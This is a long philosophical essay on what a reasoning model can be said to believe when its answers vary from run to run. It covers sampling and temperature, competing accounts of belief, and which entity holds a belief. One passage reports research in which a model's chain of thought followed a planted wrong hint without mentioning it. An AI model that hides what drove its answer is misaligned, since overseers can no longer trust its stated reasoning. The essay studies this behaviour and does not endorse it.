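# What a reasoning model believes when its answer changes from run to run

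## Why one model gives different answers, and what belief means here

A reasoning model is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that developers have trained to write out a long chain of thought before it gives a final answer. In the chain of thought, the model tries an approach, checks a step, and perhaps drops it and starts again. The model picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. A run is one complete response, from the first word of reasoning to the final answer. It is hard to say that the model changed its mind or never had a firm view, as we would say of a person, because both runs start from the same trained network and the same question, and nothing happened to the model in between. Which of the two answers, if either, did the model believe?

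The question matters outside philosophy. Lying is usually understood as saying something one believes to be false, so showing that a model lied requires some account of what it believed. The same is true of calling a model overconfident or inconsistent.

### From one token to a final answer

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "The cat sat on the", after which the model gives some probability to "mat", some to "banana" and some to "aardvark". The surrounding software then selects one token, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in, and the process repeats. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, stay the same throughout.

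Engineers call the selection step sampling, and a setting named temperature controls how random it is. At temperature 1, the software draws each token at the probability the model gave it. At any other temperature T above 0, it first raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Lower temperatures make the likeliest tokens even likelier, and higher ones make the probabilities more equal. For example, if two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, these become about 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.55 and 0.45 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always takes the likeliest token. According to *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), OpenAI and Google both let developers choose a value between 0 and 2 for those models, with 1.0 as the default. The default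 setting therefore leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

This loop produces first the chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, and then the final answer. Each token depends on everything before it. Each step passes on the text so far, along with intermediate results that the model could recompute from that text. The reasoning affects the answer, though on easy questions less often than one might think. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, switched reasoning off in two models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 95.5%, and Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 95.4%. GPT-5 got 38 questions right only with reasoning and 3 right only without it. It got nearly all the rest right either way.

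The first step in explaining how one early token can change the ending is to see how quickly runs drift apart. Suppose a chain of thought has 50 places where the most likely token has a probability of 0.9, and no uncertainty anywhere else. The chance that a run takes the most likely token at all 50 is 0.9 to the power 50, or about one in two hundred. Real chains have far more than 50 such places, so practically every run produces a different text.

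Most of these forks are harmless, such as "so" in place of "therefore", but a few can change the answer. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), Akimitsu tested 38 language models on graduate microeconomics, where the answer to a problem tends to depend on one early either-or judgement, such as whether a constraint binds. A model might give probability 0.7 to writing "the constraint binds" and 0.3 to writing that it does not. Every later token depends on which one it writes, so the run can go on to do correct algebra for the wrong case. Reasoning models often go back and recheck, so the first choice need not be final, but the recheck is also sampled text and can come out either way.

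A model's answer can change as its chain of thought grows. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) cut chains of thought short at successive steps and made the model answer immediately. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, this forced answer changed and soon changed back about three times per chain. Because these changes are temporary by definition, they are evidence that the text so far affects the current answer, but weaker evidence that it affects the final one.

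Serving hardware also adds a little randomness. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can change the result, and that order varies with the number of requests a server handles together. Identical requests can therefore get different replies even at temperature 0.

### How often the answer changes

A model's answer rarely changes between runs on questions that are easy for it. Ku also put each of the 1,037 law school questions to the models five times and counted how often all five answers matched. They matched on 92.8% of the questions for GPT-5, 91.7% for Claude Opus 4 and 93.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025. For two much smaller models, trained to imitate a larger one's reasoning, they matched on only 35.3% and 44.6%. GPT-5's five answers split on about 75 questions, but a majority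 vote among the five was wrong on only about ten of the whole set. So on most of the questions where its answers split, only one or two of the five runs were wrong.

Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, collected 100 research-level mathematics questions and put each to GPT-5.5 Pro three times. The model was right every time on 69 questions, wrong every time on 12, and right in only some runs on the remaining 19. Its answer probably changed on more than 19 questions, because three runs can miss an occasional deviation and the count treats all wrong answers as the same. The model could also search the web, so some of the variation may come from what it found there. The ordinary GPT-5.5, with 20 runs per question, had mixed results on 48, but 31% of its runs produced no answer, so some of those 48 must be questions where it gave a right answer in some runs and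 none in the others. In September 2026 newer models did better, with GPT-6 Astra solving 91 of the 100, but each had only one run per question, so their results don't show how often their answers change.

Akimitsu's economics problems lie somewhere between the two. Each model answered every version of every problem five times, at a requested temperature of zero, a setting that several reasoning models reject or ignore. The consistency score started at 1 and fell by 0.2 each time the answer changed. It averaged about 0.87, or roughly two changes for every three sets of five attempts. Adding an irrelevant passage to a problem reduced accuracy by about the same amount in models with and without reasoning. But it made the reasoning models' answers slightly less stable, while models with no reasoning mode became more likely to repeat a single answer, often a wrong one. A stable answer is therefore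 weak evidence that a model is right, and the variation that reasoning brings is not always a defect.

### What it is to believe something

Philosophers usually describe belief as an attitude towards a proposition, which is a claim that can be true or false. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes full belief from credence. Full belief is all or nothing, so you either believe that it will rain today or you do not. Credence comes in degrees between 0 and 1, and a person with a credence of 0.25 in rain thinks the chance is one in four. She does not believe that it will rain, but she may still pack an umbrella. Philosophers dispute how high a credence must be to amount to full belief.

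The other distinction is between lasting beliefs and judgements made at a particular moment. You believe that Paris is the capital of France even while you are asleep. This is a dispositional belief, which shows in what you would say and do if the matter came up. An occurrent judgement is a conclusion you are actively drawing, as when you work out that France has won more medals than Australia. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's dispositional attitudes would lie in its weights, which persist, and its occurrent ones in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes a particular text. Goldstein and Levinstein draw the line in the same place. This gives two candidates for a reasoning model's belief. A run that has just reached "so the answer is B" seems to contain an occurrent judgement. What the weights hold about the question before anyone asks it, if anything, looks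 more like a dispositional belief.

Two accounts of what it takes for a model to have a belief dominate the discussion. On interpretationism, associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system believes something when attributing that belief to it, along with suitable desires, best explains and predicts its behaviour. If a man walks to the fridge and the best explanation is that he wants a beer and believes there is one inside, then he has that desire and that belief, and nothing further has to be true of his brain. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents, which are programs built around a language model, have beliefs and desires on every viable interpretationist theory that does not also require conscious experience.

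Representationalism, the view of Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, has a stricter requirement. The system must have an inner state that represents the proposition and plays the right part in producing what the system does. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that shows what such a state might look like in a network. Researchers trained a language model on bare lists of moves from the board game Othello. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations, to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. A probe might pick up information that the model never uses, so the further test is to edit the activations and see whether the model's next moves change to suit the altered board. A representationalist who wants to know whether a model believes B would look for a state that passes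 both tests.

Unstable answers are a problem for both accounts. If behaviour varies too much, no ascription of belief predicts it well, and if an inner state guides the output in one run but not the next, there is less reason to call it a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They mean the way answers shift with the wording of a prompt. One reply they consider is that each session produces a separate agent, which concerns which entity holds the belief. Variation between runs is a purer form of the problem, because the wording stays the same.

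Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" tempt people to see these systems as more human than they are. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, introduces a more cautious term, quasi-belief. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour is interpretable as that of a system that believes it. This uses the interpretationist's test without claiming that passing it is all there is to belief. One can then use what a model quasi-believes to predict what it will do, while leaving open whether it has a mind. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this only postpones the difficulty. By this standard ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that ran on simple scripts, could count as quasi-desiring to know more about the person typing, and sooner or later one has to decide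 whether a quasi-belief is a belief.

That seems right as far as it goes, but the split answer is a problem whether or not models have minds. We would still need to know which of two answers to ascribe to a model with a mind, and to predict the next run of a model without one. A more serious worry is that quasi-belief is mostly about behaviour, while one of the candidates for the model's belief is an inner state. Chalmers's earlier paper helps here because it allows for representations and goals in systems that may have no mind, the simplest being a thermostat. From here on, "belief" can have this thinner sense, which includes inner states as well as patterns of behaviour.

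### One question, 100 runs

In an invented example, an experimenter asks a reasoning model the same question 100 times, in the same words and at the same temperature. The question has two possible answers, A and B. After reasoning, the model answers A in 70 runs and B in 30. The experimenter then forces it to answer another 100 times without reasoning, and it answers A in 45 runs and B in 55. The example treats these counts as the model's true rates, because in a real experiment 55 out of 100 would be too close to an even split to mean much. The rates would change if the experimenter changed the temperature, which is one difficulty with reading them as degrees of belief.

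Now take one of the 30 runs that ended in B. Four views compete over what the model believed in it.

| View | What the model believed in the run that ended in B |
|---|---|
| End-of-chain view: the belief is the answer that the run reaches | B |
| Distribution view: the belief is a credence, given by the share of runs ending in each answer | A with credence 0.7 and B with credence 0.3, as in every other run |
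| Prior-disposition view: the belief is a state the model is in before reasoning starts | B by a narrow margin, going by the forced answers, and already so before the first word of reasoning |
| No-settled-belief view: where runs split, the model has no determinate belief on the question | Neither A nor B; the run merely ended in B |

The end-of-chain view and the prior-disposition view both give B here, but only by coincidence. In any of the 70 runs that ended in A, the model believes A on the end-of-chain view, while on the prior-disposition view it still leans slightly towards B, even though its reasoning in that run went against that lean. The other two views give the same result as before.

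## The view that the belief is the answer one chain reaches

On the end-of-chain view, a reasoning model believes whatever it concludes after working a question out in its chain of thought, so in the run that ended in B it believed B. On this view, the model is in much the same position as a person who is asked what 17 times 24 is, says "about 400", and then works out on paper that it is 408. She now believes the answer is 408. Her guess may show that she is good at rough estimates, but nobody would report it as her opinion once she had done the calculation, or average the two numbers.

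### Reaching an answer and believing it

Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, argues that when you settle for yourself that something is true, you already believe it. Action is different, because you can decide to change your shoes and still be wearing the old ones. Even a decision to raise your arm can fail if the arm goes numb. But you can't conclude that the drive to the airport takes forty-five minutes and then find that something has stopped you believing it. Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, similarly treats believing something as taking it to be settled. If this carries over to models, once a run has reached its conclusion we need not look for a further state that is the real belief.

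Not every sentence in a chain of thought is a conclusion, though. A model may write "suppose the constraint binds", reason from that for a page and then drop it. Hieronymi separates believing from supposing by what other people can ask of you. If you believe that the butler did it, they can ask for your evidence and call you inconsistent if your other opinions don't fit, but they can't do either if you are only supposing it for the sake of argument. A run meets a rough version of this standard for belief when it answers B, gives grounds for B if the user asks why, and relies on B in what it writes next.

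She also separates reasons that bear on whether something is true from reasons that bear only on whether it would be good to believe it. Suppose your life depends on giving convincing testimony that the butler is innocent, and you are a terrible liar. You have a good reason to want the belief, but finding that reason convincing does not make you think he is innocent. Similarly, a run might print B because the user hopes to hear it, although its reasoning pointed to A. B is then not a conclusion in her sense, so the end-of-chain view is better stated as a claim about what the reasoning concludes than about what the run prints.

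### What the earlier steps amount to

A run passes through many states before it concludes, and Staffel supplies terms for them in *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*. Transitional attitudes are those a person forms while still deliberating, and terminal attitudes are those that conclude the deliberation. In her example, Detective Fletcher is at first 90% confident that Fred is the murderer, because the real killer has framed him. Without gathering any new evidence, Fletcher notices details that don't add up, and she finishes 2% confident and believing that Fred is innocent. Her 90% confidence was reasonable at that stage, but only transitional. Staffel, whose book *Unfinished Business* (2025) is about transitional attitudes, holds that a credence can be either transitional or terminal. On the account she borrows from the philosopher Jane Friedman, outright belief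 can only be terminal, because it is incoherent to believe an answer while still inquiring into the question.

Another of her characters, a logic student called Una, suggests how to interpret forced answers. Una has to say whether a formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true whatever the truth values of its parts. She starts out 50% confident that it is, becomes 80% confident after writing out a truth table, and begins a proof as a check. In one version of the story she finishes the proof and is practically certain. In the other she runs out of time and writes "tautology" because she is 80% confident. A forced answer resembles Una's hurried one. On the end-of-chain view, the 55 forced answers for B in the invented example are evidence of where the model's deliberation starts, not of what it believes.

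*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) divides a chain of thought into steps 1 to K and defines p_k(a) as the probability that the final answer is a, given the question and the first k steps. Each run traces a sequence p_0, p_1, …, p_K. In a run that ended in B, p_k(B) starts at 0.3, because 30% of all runs end in B. It might rise to 0.6 when the run adopts one reading of the problem, fall to 0.4 during a recheck, and be close to 1 by the last step. Everything before the end is, in Staffel's terms, at most a transitional credence. If the probability is often close to 1 long before the chain ends, as some experiments suggest, a defender of the view would have to say that the belief forms at that earlier point.

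But the high value at the end is weak evidence of conviction. A language model that has just written "so the answer is B" will nearly always print B next, whether or not it has anything like a belief that B is correct. A conclusion that holds up afterwards would be stronger evidence. According to Staffel, terminal attitudes are stable, in that people usually give them up only when they get new information or come to doubt their own reasoning, and people use them to revise their other opinions. An experimenter could look for both features by continuing the run.

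It can be hard to tell when a person has finished deliberating. Staffel provisionally suggests that deliberation ends when the person completes whatever procedure she was using, so a less careful student has finished after the truth table but Una has not. The boundary is clearer in reasoning models, because a marker in the text separates the chain of thought from the answer. A run that produces no answer, as some of GPT-5.5's did on the research mathematics questions, has no belief on the question, or at most a suspended judgement. If a run concludes only that B is likelier than A, its terminal attitude is a credence.

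If A and B can't both be right, at least 30 of the 100 runs reached a wrong answer. Those answers can still count as beliefs, because bad reasoning can lead to conclusions too.

### Who holds the belief

If one person worked the same problem 100 times and concluded A 70 times and B 30 times, we would think her confused. The end-of-chain view implies the same about the model unless its 100 conclusions belong to different believers, or at least to separate strands of one believer. A defender of the view therefore has to say what the believer is, which philosophers call the individuation problem. The possible answers differ a good deal in how many believers they imply in the invented example.

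| Candidate | What it is | Believers in the 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The network as its design and weights define it | One, with conflicting conclusions |
| Physical instance | Particular hardware running the model | One per machine, and a machine may handle runs of both sorts |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever hardware | 100 |
| Thread | A series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before | 100 |
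| Persona within an instance | The part of a conversation in which the model keeps up one character | 100, or more if the character changes partway |
| Persona across instances | The machinery in the model that produces a given character wherever it appears | One, if every run is in the usual assistant character |

Chalmers favours the view that we talk to a thread. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives his reasons for rejecting the model. It is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere. It stays the same throughout a conversation, while the thing we talk to seems to change as we tell it things. It also behaves so differently in different contexts that no single description of its character fits. Hardware is a poor candidate too, because a service may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may handle many people's conversations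 at once. That leaves something tied to the conversation, such as a thread or a virtual instance. Chalmers prefers threads because some services switch between a standard model and a reasoning model partway through, and he wants to count one interlocutor across the switch. Beckmann and Butlin would count two. This disagreement doesn't affect the 100 runs, since each uses one model from start to finish.

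Goldstein and Lederman (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Claude's Right to Die?* by comparing two stories. In the film *Her*, a single artificial agent holds thousands of conversations at once. In the other story, someone copies a brain into thousands of clones, who then live separate lives. Goldstein and Lederman think today's systems resemble the clones, because instances in different conversations don't share information, they compete ruthlessly when researchers have them play prisoner's dilemma games against each other, and with different prompts one will act as a careful research assistant and another as a political zealot.

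Only some of this applies to 100 runs on one question. The prompts are identical, so the contrast between the assistant and the zealot doesn't arise. The games included models from several companies, and rivalry between different models is weaker evidence than rivalry between copies of one model would be. The point about information does apply, because the runs are like clones whose memories are the same only until they open the exam paper. If run 12 finds a neat argument for A, run 57 can't use it, whereas the agent in *Her* could use in one conversation what it had just worked out in another.

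### What passes from one token to the next

All this assumes that one run is a single thing that can reason its way to a conclusion. Jonathan Birch denies that chatbots have the continuity this requires, in a 2025 paper that *What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes at length. He argues that each step in a conversation is a separate processing event, perhaps in a different data centre, linked to the others only by a written record. He compares this to a patient seeing a new doctor at every appointment. If the old doctor promised that a full transcript would make the new doctor the same person, the patient would rightly object.

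Beckmann and Butlin answer by looking at what a language model passes along besides text. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates one after another. Each layer contains attention heads. For each token, a head computes a key, which works like a label for the kind of information on offer, and a value, which is the information itself. The software stores both in the KV cache. At a later token, the head computes a query, compares it with all the stored keys, and adds in the stored values in proportion to how well their keys match. So the processing of token 101 draws on what the model computed at the previous 100 tokens as well as on the tokens themselves. Beckmann and Butlin call these links attention streams. By their count, a prediction at token 101 in Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, draws on 64,000 of them, from 8 heads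 in each of 80 layers across 100 earlier tokens.

The better evidence concerns what the streams carry, because numbers alone don't make a mind. Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A pattern of activity representing "rabbit" was already present at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. Attention carried the pattern forward and steered the words towards the rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin regard this as something like an intention. A conclusion reached halfway through a chain of thought, such as that the constraint binds, could persist in the same way. But the example also slightly supports a rival view, because the plan existed before the second line began, and any rerun from that point would have started with it too. Only what a run works out after its text diverges from the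 others belongs to that run alone.

A sceptic could answer that the cache adds nothing to the transcript, because the same weights and text will always produce practically the same stored values. When a conversation moves to a new server, the usual practice is to rebuild the cache from the text. Beckmann and Butlin accept this and say that the new server recreates the earlier states, so the move interrupts their continuity but doesn't break it. They also tested the open model Qwen 3 32B on a conversation in which it had drifted into talking as though it were conscious. They left the words unchanged but edited the stored values at the model's own past tokens, shifting them by about 15% towards its usual assistant character. When asked ten times who it was before the edit, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. After the edit, it called itself a "language model" every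 time. This is one small, preliminary test, but it suggests that the model uses its stored states and does not work everything out again from the words.

Keeling and Street reply differently to the example of the doctors. They argue that two copies of one model are exact functional duplicates, and that it would be much less odd to call the two doctors continuous if the second had exactly the first one's memories and dispositions. They also read Birch's worry more narrowly than Beckmann and Butlin do, as one about moves between different machines or different routes through a model. Many large models send each token to only some of their sub-networks. Beckmann and Butlin point out that all tokens share the attention layers whatever the routing, so the streams stay intact.

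The outcome of this argument may not matter much for the end-of-chain view, though. Birch asks whether the same someone is there throughout, and a conclusion can emerge without that. A hospital can reach a diagnosis through six doctors who each read the notes and add a test result, even if none of them saw the patient twice. If belief has the thin sense adopted earlier, a run could reach B the same way. The view does need some link that makes the later steps depend on the earlier ones, and both sides agree that the transcript, at least, provides one.

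### Seventy believers in A and thirty in B

If the believer is a virtual instance, the invented example contains 70 believers in A and 30 believers in B. None of them believes both, and none has a credence of 0.7 in A unless its own reasoning ended there. The 70/30 split describes the population, just as a panel of twelve can divide nine to three without anyone on it being 75% sure. On this view, runs vary because different believers reach different answers, so there is no need to assume a hidden opinion that some runs express badly.

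Beckmann and Butlin think it is a serious possibility that the believer is the machinery behind a character, such as the helpful assistant. That machinery is present wherever the character appears, so all 100 runs would belong to one mind that believes both A and B. They suggest that a mind with many branches that disagree is no stranger than a person who believes different things at different times, since different experiences explain the difference in both cases. In their example, two users give two instances conflicting news. But when the prompts are the same, different experiences can't explain the disagreement, because the runs ending in A and those ending in B differ only in which tokens the sampler happened to draw.

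This also makes regenerated answers awkward. Many chat services have a button that produces a fresh answer to the same question. A user who gets A, presses it and gets B would naturally say that the assistant changed its answer. On the end-of-chain view with virtual instances, the software has instead abandoned a believer in A and started a believer in B, which seems a drastic result of pressing a button. Goldstein and Lederman more or less accept this. They discuss "forking", where a user reruns a chat from an earlier point, and think there is a case that the original instance doesn't survive it, just as many people would not count being sent back to their 2015 selves as survival. A defender who finds that too dramatic can say only that the model believed A in the first run and B in the second. If someone does a sum, forgets it overnight and gets a different result the next day, we can say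 she had two beliefs without supposing that there were two people.

Saying less about the number of believers doesn't settle whether a run believes its answer if a random draw decided between A and B. Hieronymi's account leaves room to say that it does. She is willing to imagine a pill that makes you take something to be true, and you would then believe it even though you hadn't weighed reasons for it. In a reasoning model the draw usually settles one step, and the run still has to reason from there. But such a belief is fragile. If you found out that a coin toss had fixed one line of your proof, you would go back and check it, and a run that learned of the 70 other runs would have the same reason to reconsider.

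### Beliefs that end with the conversation

Suppose each of the 100 runs stops as soon as it has printed its letter. The weights haven't changed, so the next run will start where the last one did. It seems strange to call something a belief when it disappears within a second of appearing. Eric Schwitzgebel's approach in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* supports this worry, because it holds that sincerely endorsing a claim is not enough for believing it. You also have to live accordingly, and a run that ends immediately has no chance to do so.

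The usual reply is that a short-lived belief is still a belief. A person who works out the sum and then dies did believe it was 408. A saved conversation also needn't be over, and Goldstein and Lederman compare a pause to dreamless sleep, provided that someone later resumes the chat. Schwitzgebel's demand can then be turned into a test by resuming the 30 conversations that ended in B and setting a task in each whose right solution depends on whether A or B is true. If the model acts on B and defends it when the user asks for reasons, the final answer was more than a token at the end of a text. If the model returns to A in many of the conversations without any new argument, it's hard to see what the belief in B consisted in. Reasoning models that work as agents face a version of this test all the time, since they may spend hours building on something they concluded early in the job.

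So the objection is strongest for runs that contain only a question and an answer, where there is little conduct to look at. Even then, although the particular conclusion disappears with the text, the knowledge the model used to reach it is in the weights and will be available in the next run, along with any tendency the model had to conclude A rather than B.

### What "the model" believes

Users ask what Claude thinks about a question, and companies that evaluate models before release want to know what GPT-6 believes or whether it's being honest. They are usually asking about the model rather than a single run. On the end-of-chain view, there may be no answer to give them, because the view assigns beliefs to individual runs, and the runs disagree.

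A defender can treat talk of what the model believes like "economists believe that rent control reduces supply", which is true if enough economists believe it. This works well on easy questions. GPT-5 rarely changed its answer to a law school admission question, and there is little harm in saying that the model believes the answers it always gave. It would also be odd to count 100 runs as 100 separate believers that Paris is the capital of France. Goldstein and Lederman are interpretationists, and as Beckmann and Butlin describe their standard, it also counts against dividing the system too finely. A hundred believers who agree about almost everything and differ over one question seem finely divided. A sensible compromise would credit the model with what all its runs would say, and each run with its own conclusions on other questions.

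On the remaining questions, where the answers are split, the case against treating the model as a believer is weaker than it looks. It rests mainly on evidence that models behave incoherently across different contexts. When the wording is fixed, the behaviour is quite regular. About 70 of every 100 runs end in A, and that rate is the best predictor of the next run. A run's own conclusion does explain the code it writes or the advice it gives, and that may be all that matters to a user who sees one answer. But an evaluator has to judge runs that haven't happened yet, and the end-of-chain view assigns no belief to a run until it is over.

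## The view that the belief is the distribution of answers over many runs

The distribution view gives an evaluator a basis for predicting the next run's answer. If the model's belief is a credence in each answer, equal to the share of runs that end in it, then the model has the same credences in all 100 runs of the invented example, and each run's letter is a random draw from them.

Many researchers already infer credences this way. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of asking a model who directed *Fight Club*. If the model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 trials, the researcher infers a credence of about 95%. If it names him in only 40 and splits the rest between Quentin Tarantino and Sofia Coppola, the researcher infers about 40%. This method assumes that the rate at which a model generates an answer equals its credence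 that the answer is correct, which Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) call faithfulness in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. Researchers usually make this assumption without stating it. The assumption can fail because a credence concerns what is true, while the rate comes from random draws that the software makes.

### Estimating the answer distribution

When a model answers in one token, the share is simply the probability that the network gives that token. For *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), researchers read the probability of "yes" directly from models with public weights. With closed models such as GPT-5, they asked the same question several times and counted the answers. With a reasoning model, public weights are not enough, because the answer depends on which chain of thought the model happens to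 write first. The share is then a sum over all possible trajectories:

P(a | x) = Σ_τ P(τ | x) × P(a | x, τ)

Here x is the prompt, a is an answer and τ is a trajectory. The first factor is the probability that the model writes τ, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The second is the probability that the model then gives answer a.

For example, suppose that 75% of runs on an economics problem start by deciding that a constraint binds, and that 90% of these end in A. Of the other 25%, only 10% end in A. The overall share of A is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. But once a run has passed this first step, its probability of ending in A is either 90% or 10%, not 70%.

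Real chains of thought have far too many possible trajectories to sum over. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that researchers should still study the whole distribution, since a single chain is one sample from it, and that they can do so by sampling repeatedly. If k of n runs end in a, then k/n estimates the true share p. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) includes a proof that this estimate is right on average and has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the estimate. For a share of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.10 with 20 runs and 0.05 with 100, and halving it takes four times as many runs.

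A small number of runs therefore gives only a rough estimate of how often a model gives an answer. Ku and Akimitsu both used five, which gives a standard error of about 0.20. A model that gives an answer 70% of the time will give it five times in a row about 17% of the time, so the model's answers must have been split on some questions where all five matched. More runs would measure the rate more precisely, but they can't show that the rate is a credence.

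### Credence as a tendency to sample

The best argument that the distribution of answers could be a credence comes from work on human minds. In *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, the philosopher Thomas Icard starts from three conditions that he thinks anything must meet to count as a person's subjective probability, or credence. It should capture how plausible the possibilities look to that person, respond to evidence, and combine with what she wants to guide what she does.

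Older accounts define credence through behaviour, such as the odds at which someone thinks a bet is fair. Icard instead defends the sampling hypothesis, which holds that the mind contains models of parts of the world that can generate examples, and that a person's credence in something is roughly how often her model would generate it. He illustrates this with a neural network of five units, which stand for a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink. The units switch on and off at random, with chances that depend on which others are on, so each run produces a room. With the window and lamp held on, 81% of the rooms contain a chair, compared with 24% when the stove and sink are held on instead.

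The network stores neither number, only the strengths of the connections between its units. These strengths fix 80 different conditional probabilities, which anyone can estimate by running the network. This answers an old objection that people can't have credences because there would be far too many to store. It also explains why people don't feel as if they have a precise credence, such as 0.81, in anything. Icard does not expect people to know their own sampling tendencies by introspection.

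A reasoning model resembles this network in the relevant ways. Its weights hold no list of credences, and the 0.7 in the invented example appears only over many runs. A run that can't report the figure is in the same position as a person who can't introspect her own credence.

The hypothesis also explains probability matching. People who see one event on 70% of trials and another on 30% predict the two in about those proportions, though they ought to predict the first every time. We should expect this if each person imagines one outcome and reports it. Imagining two and breaking ties at random gives the same result, while someone who took the majority among three would name the more common event 78% of the time. Icard cites a review of several decades of such studies in which people seemed to draw more samples when more was at stake.

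Reasoning models fit this pattern better than people do in one respect. A group of people can divide 70/30 because its members differ, like the panel of twelve in the last section, even if nobody is 70% sure. To rule this out, a psychologist has to ask the same person twice, and people remember what they said. The psychologists Vul and Pashler asked people to estimate quantities, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, and asked again either the same day or three weeks later, when memory would interfere less. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the improvement was larger after three weeks. That suggests each person knew more than any one guess reflected. Runs of a model share the same weights and have no access to earlier runs, so an experimenter can repeat the question at once, and differences between individuals can't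 explain the split.

Some evidence also suggests that answer shares meet Icard's second condition. Macar and colleagues put exam questions to a reasoning model 100 times each, with and without a note such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They kept 40 questions on which the note raised the share of the suggested answer by at least ten percentage points. They took chains of thought that had followed the note without mentioning it, and copied longer and longer openings of these chains into a prompt without the note. The share of the suggested answer usually rose gradually as the openings got longer. The note had apparently influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back and check. An expert's opinion is evidence, so this looks like a credence responding to evidence, although the suggestions were all wrong and the researchers selected questions on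 which the note had worked.

### Steady credences and variable answers

On the distribution view, the model has only 0.3 credence in B even in a run that prints B. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020), an account of human judgement, shows how this can happen without anything going wrong. A woman at a village fair wonders how likely she is to knock a coconut off its stick with one throw. She recalls or imagines N throws, counts the S that succeed, and reports (S + β)/(N + 2β), where β sets how far she hedges to allow for her small sample. If she imagines one throw and it succeeds, the share of successes is 1, but with β at 1 she reports two thirds.

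Suppose her underlying probability of success is 0.7 and she imagines five throws each time. With four hits she reports 0.71, and with two hits 0.43. Her answers vary, but her model of the throw stays the same. Her answers average 0.64 instead of 0.7 because she hedges every estimate towards a half. So even when variable answers come from a steady credence, their average may not equal it, and an observer has to know how she turns samples into answers to infer that credence.

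A reasoning model may attempt a problem several times in a single chain of thought and then give the answer it reached most often. If each attempt independently favours A with probability 0.7, a majority of three attempts gives A in 78% of runs, and a majority of five in 84%. Attempts within a chain are not independent, since the model can read the earlier ones, so these figures are only illustrations. But they suggest that the share of runs ending in A could rise with the length of the reasoning while the credence behind each attempt stayed at 0.7.

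The gap between answer frequency and credence is widest for anyone who always gives the likeliest answer. Icard's example is a die with five red sides and one green side. Any adult asked to guess the next throw will say red. She would say red in 100 of 100 trials, but her credence in red would still be five sixths. Matta and colleagues point out that a rational agent who cares only about being right gives the answer it has most credence in. A perfectly rational model with that goal would therefore violate their sampling assumption on every question it had any doubt about.

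Some doubts never show up as different answers. Icard bases his belief that P and NP, two classes of computational problems, are distinct on expert opinion and the mathematical evidence, not on being able to imagine more scenarios in which they are. A model could say in every run that they are distinct and add that nobody has proved it. That answer's share would be 1, and the doubt would be in the wording. Icard thinks that sampling is most likely to explain judgements on questions of middling difficulty, where people have a rich intuitive model of the subject and no obvious best answer.

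### What the temperature setting changes

Keeling and Street's first objection is that the user can change the frequencies by changing the temperature. Suppose a model answers a question with one token, A or B, and gives A a probability of 0.7 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the software squares both probabilities and rescales them, so A gets 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845. At temperature 2, A gets about 0.60, and at temperature 0 the answer is always A. The weights are the same throughout. If the model has a credence, it should lie in those trained weights, and a user shouldn't be able to alter it by changing the temperature.

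Other settings have similar effects. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. If p is 0.6, that set contains only A, so B never appears.

Temperature can have a larger effect on a reasoning model, because it applies to every token in the chain. In the economics example, suppose the early decision about the constraint and the later choice between A and B each come down to one token. At temperature 0.5, the chance of deciding that the constraint binds rises from 0.75 to 0.9, and the chance of A after that decision rises from 0.9 to about 0.99. The overall share of A rises from 0.7 to 0.89, compared with 0.845 for a one-token answer. In a real chain of thought, with hundreds of forks, nobody could calculate the share at one temperature from the share at another.

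Keeling and Street suggest that those who use the method could reply that one temperature is special. Developers typically train the network at temperature 1, so training shaped the probabilities at that setting. Top-p sampling with p at 1, which excludes no tokens, is special for the same reason. If this is right, other settings give a distorted reading of a signal that exists regardless of the setting.

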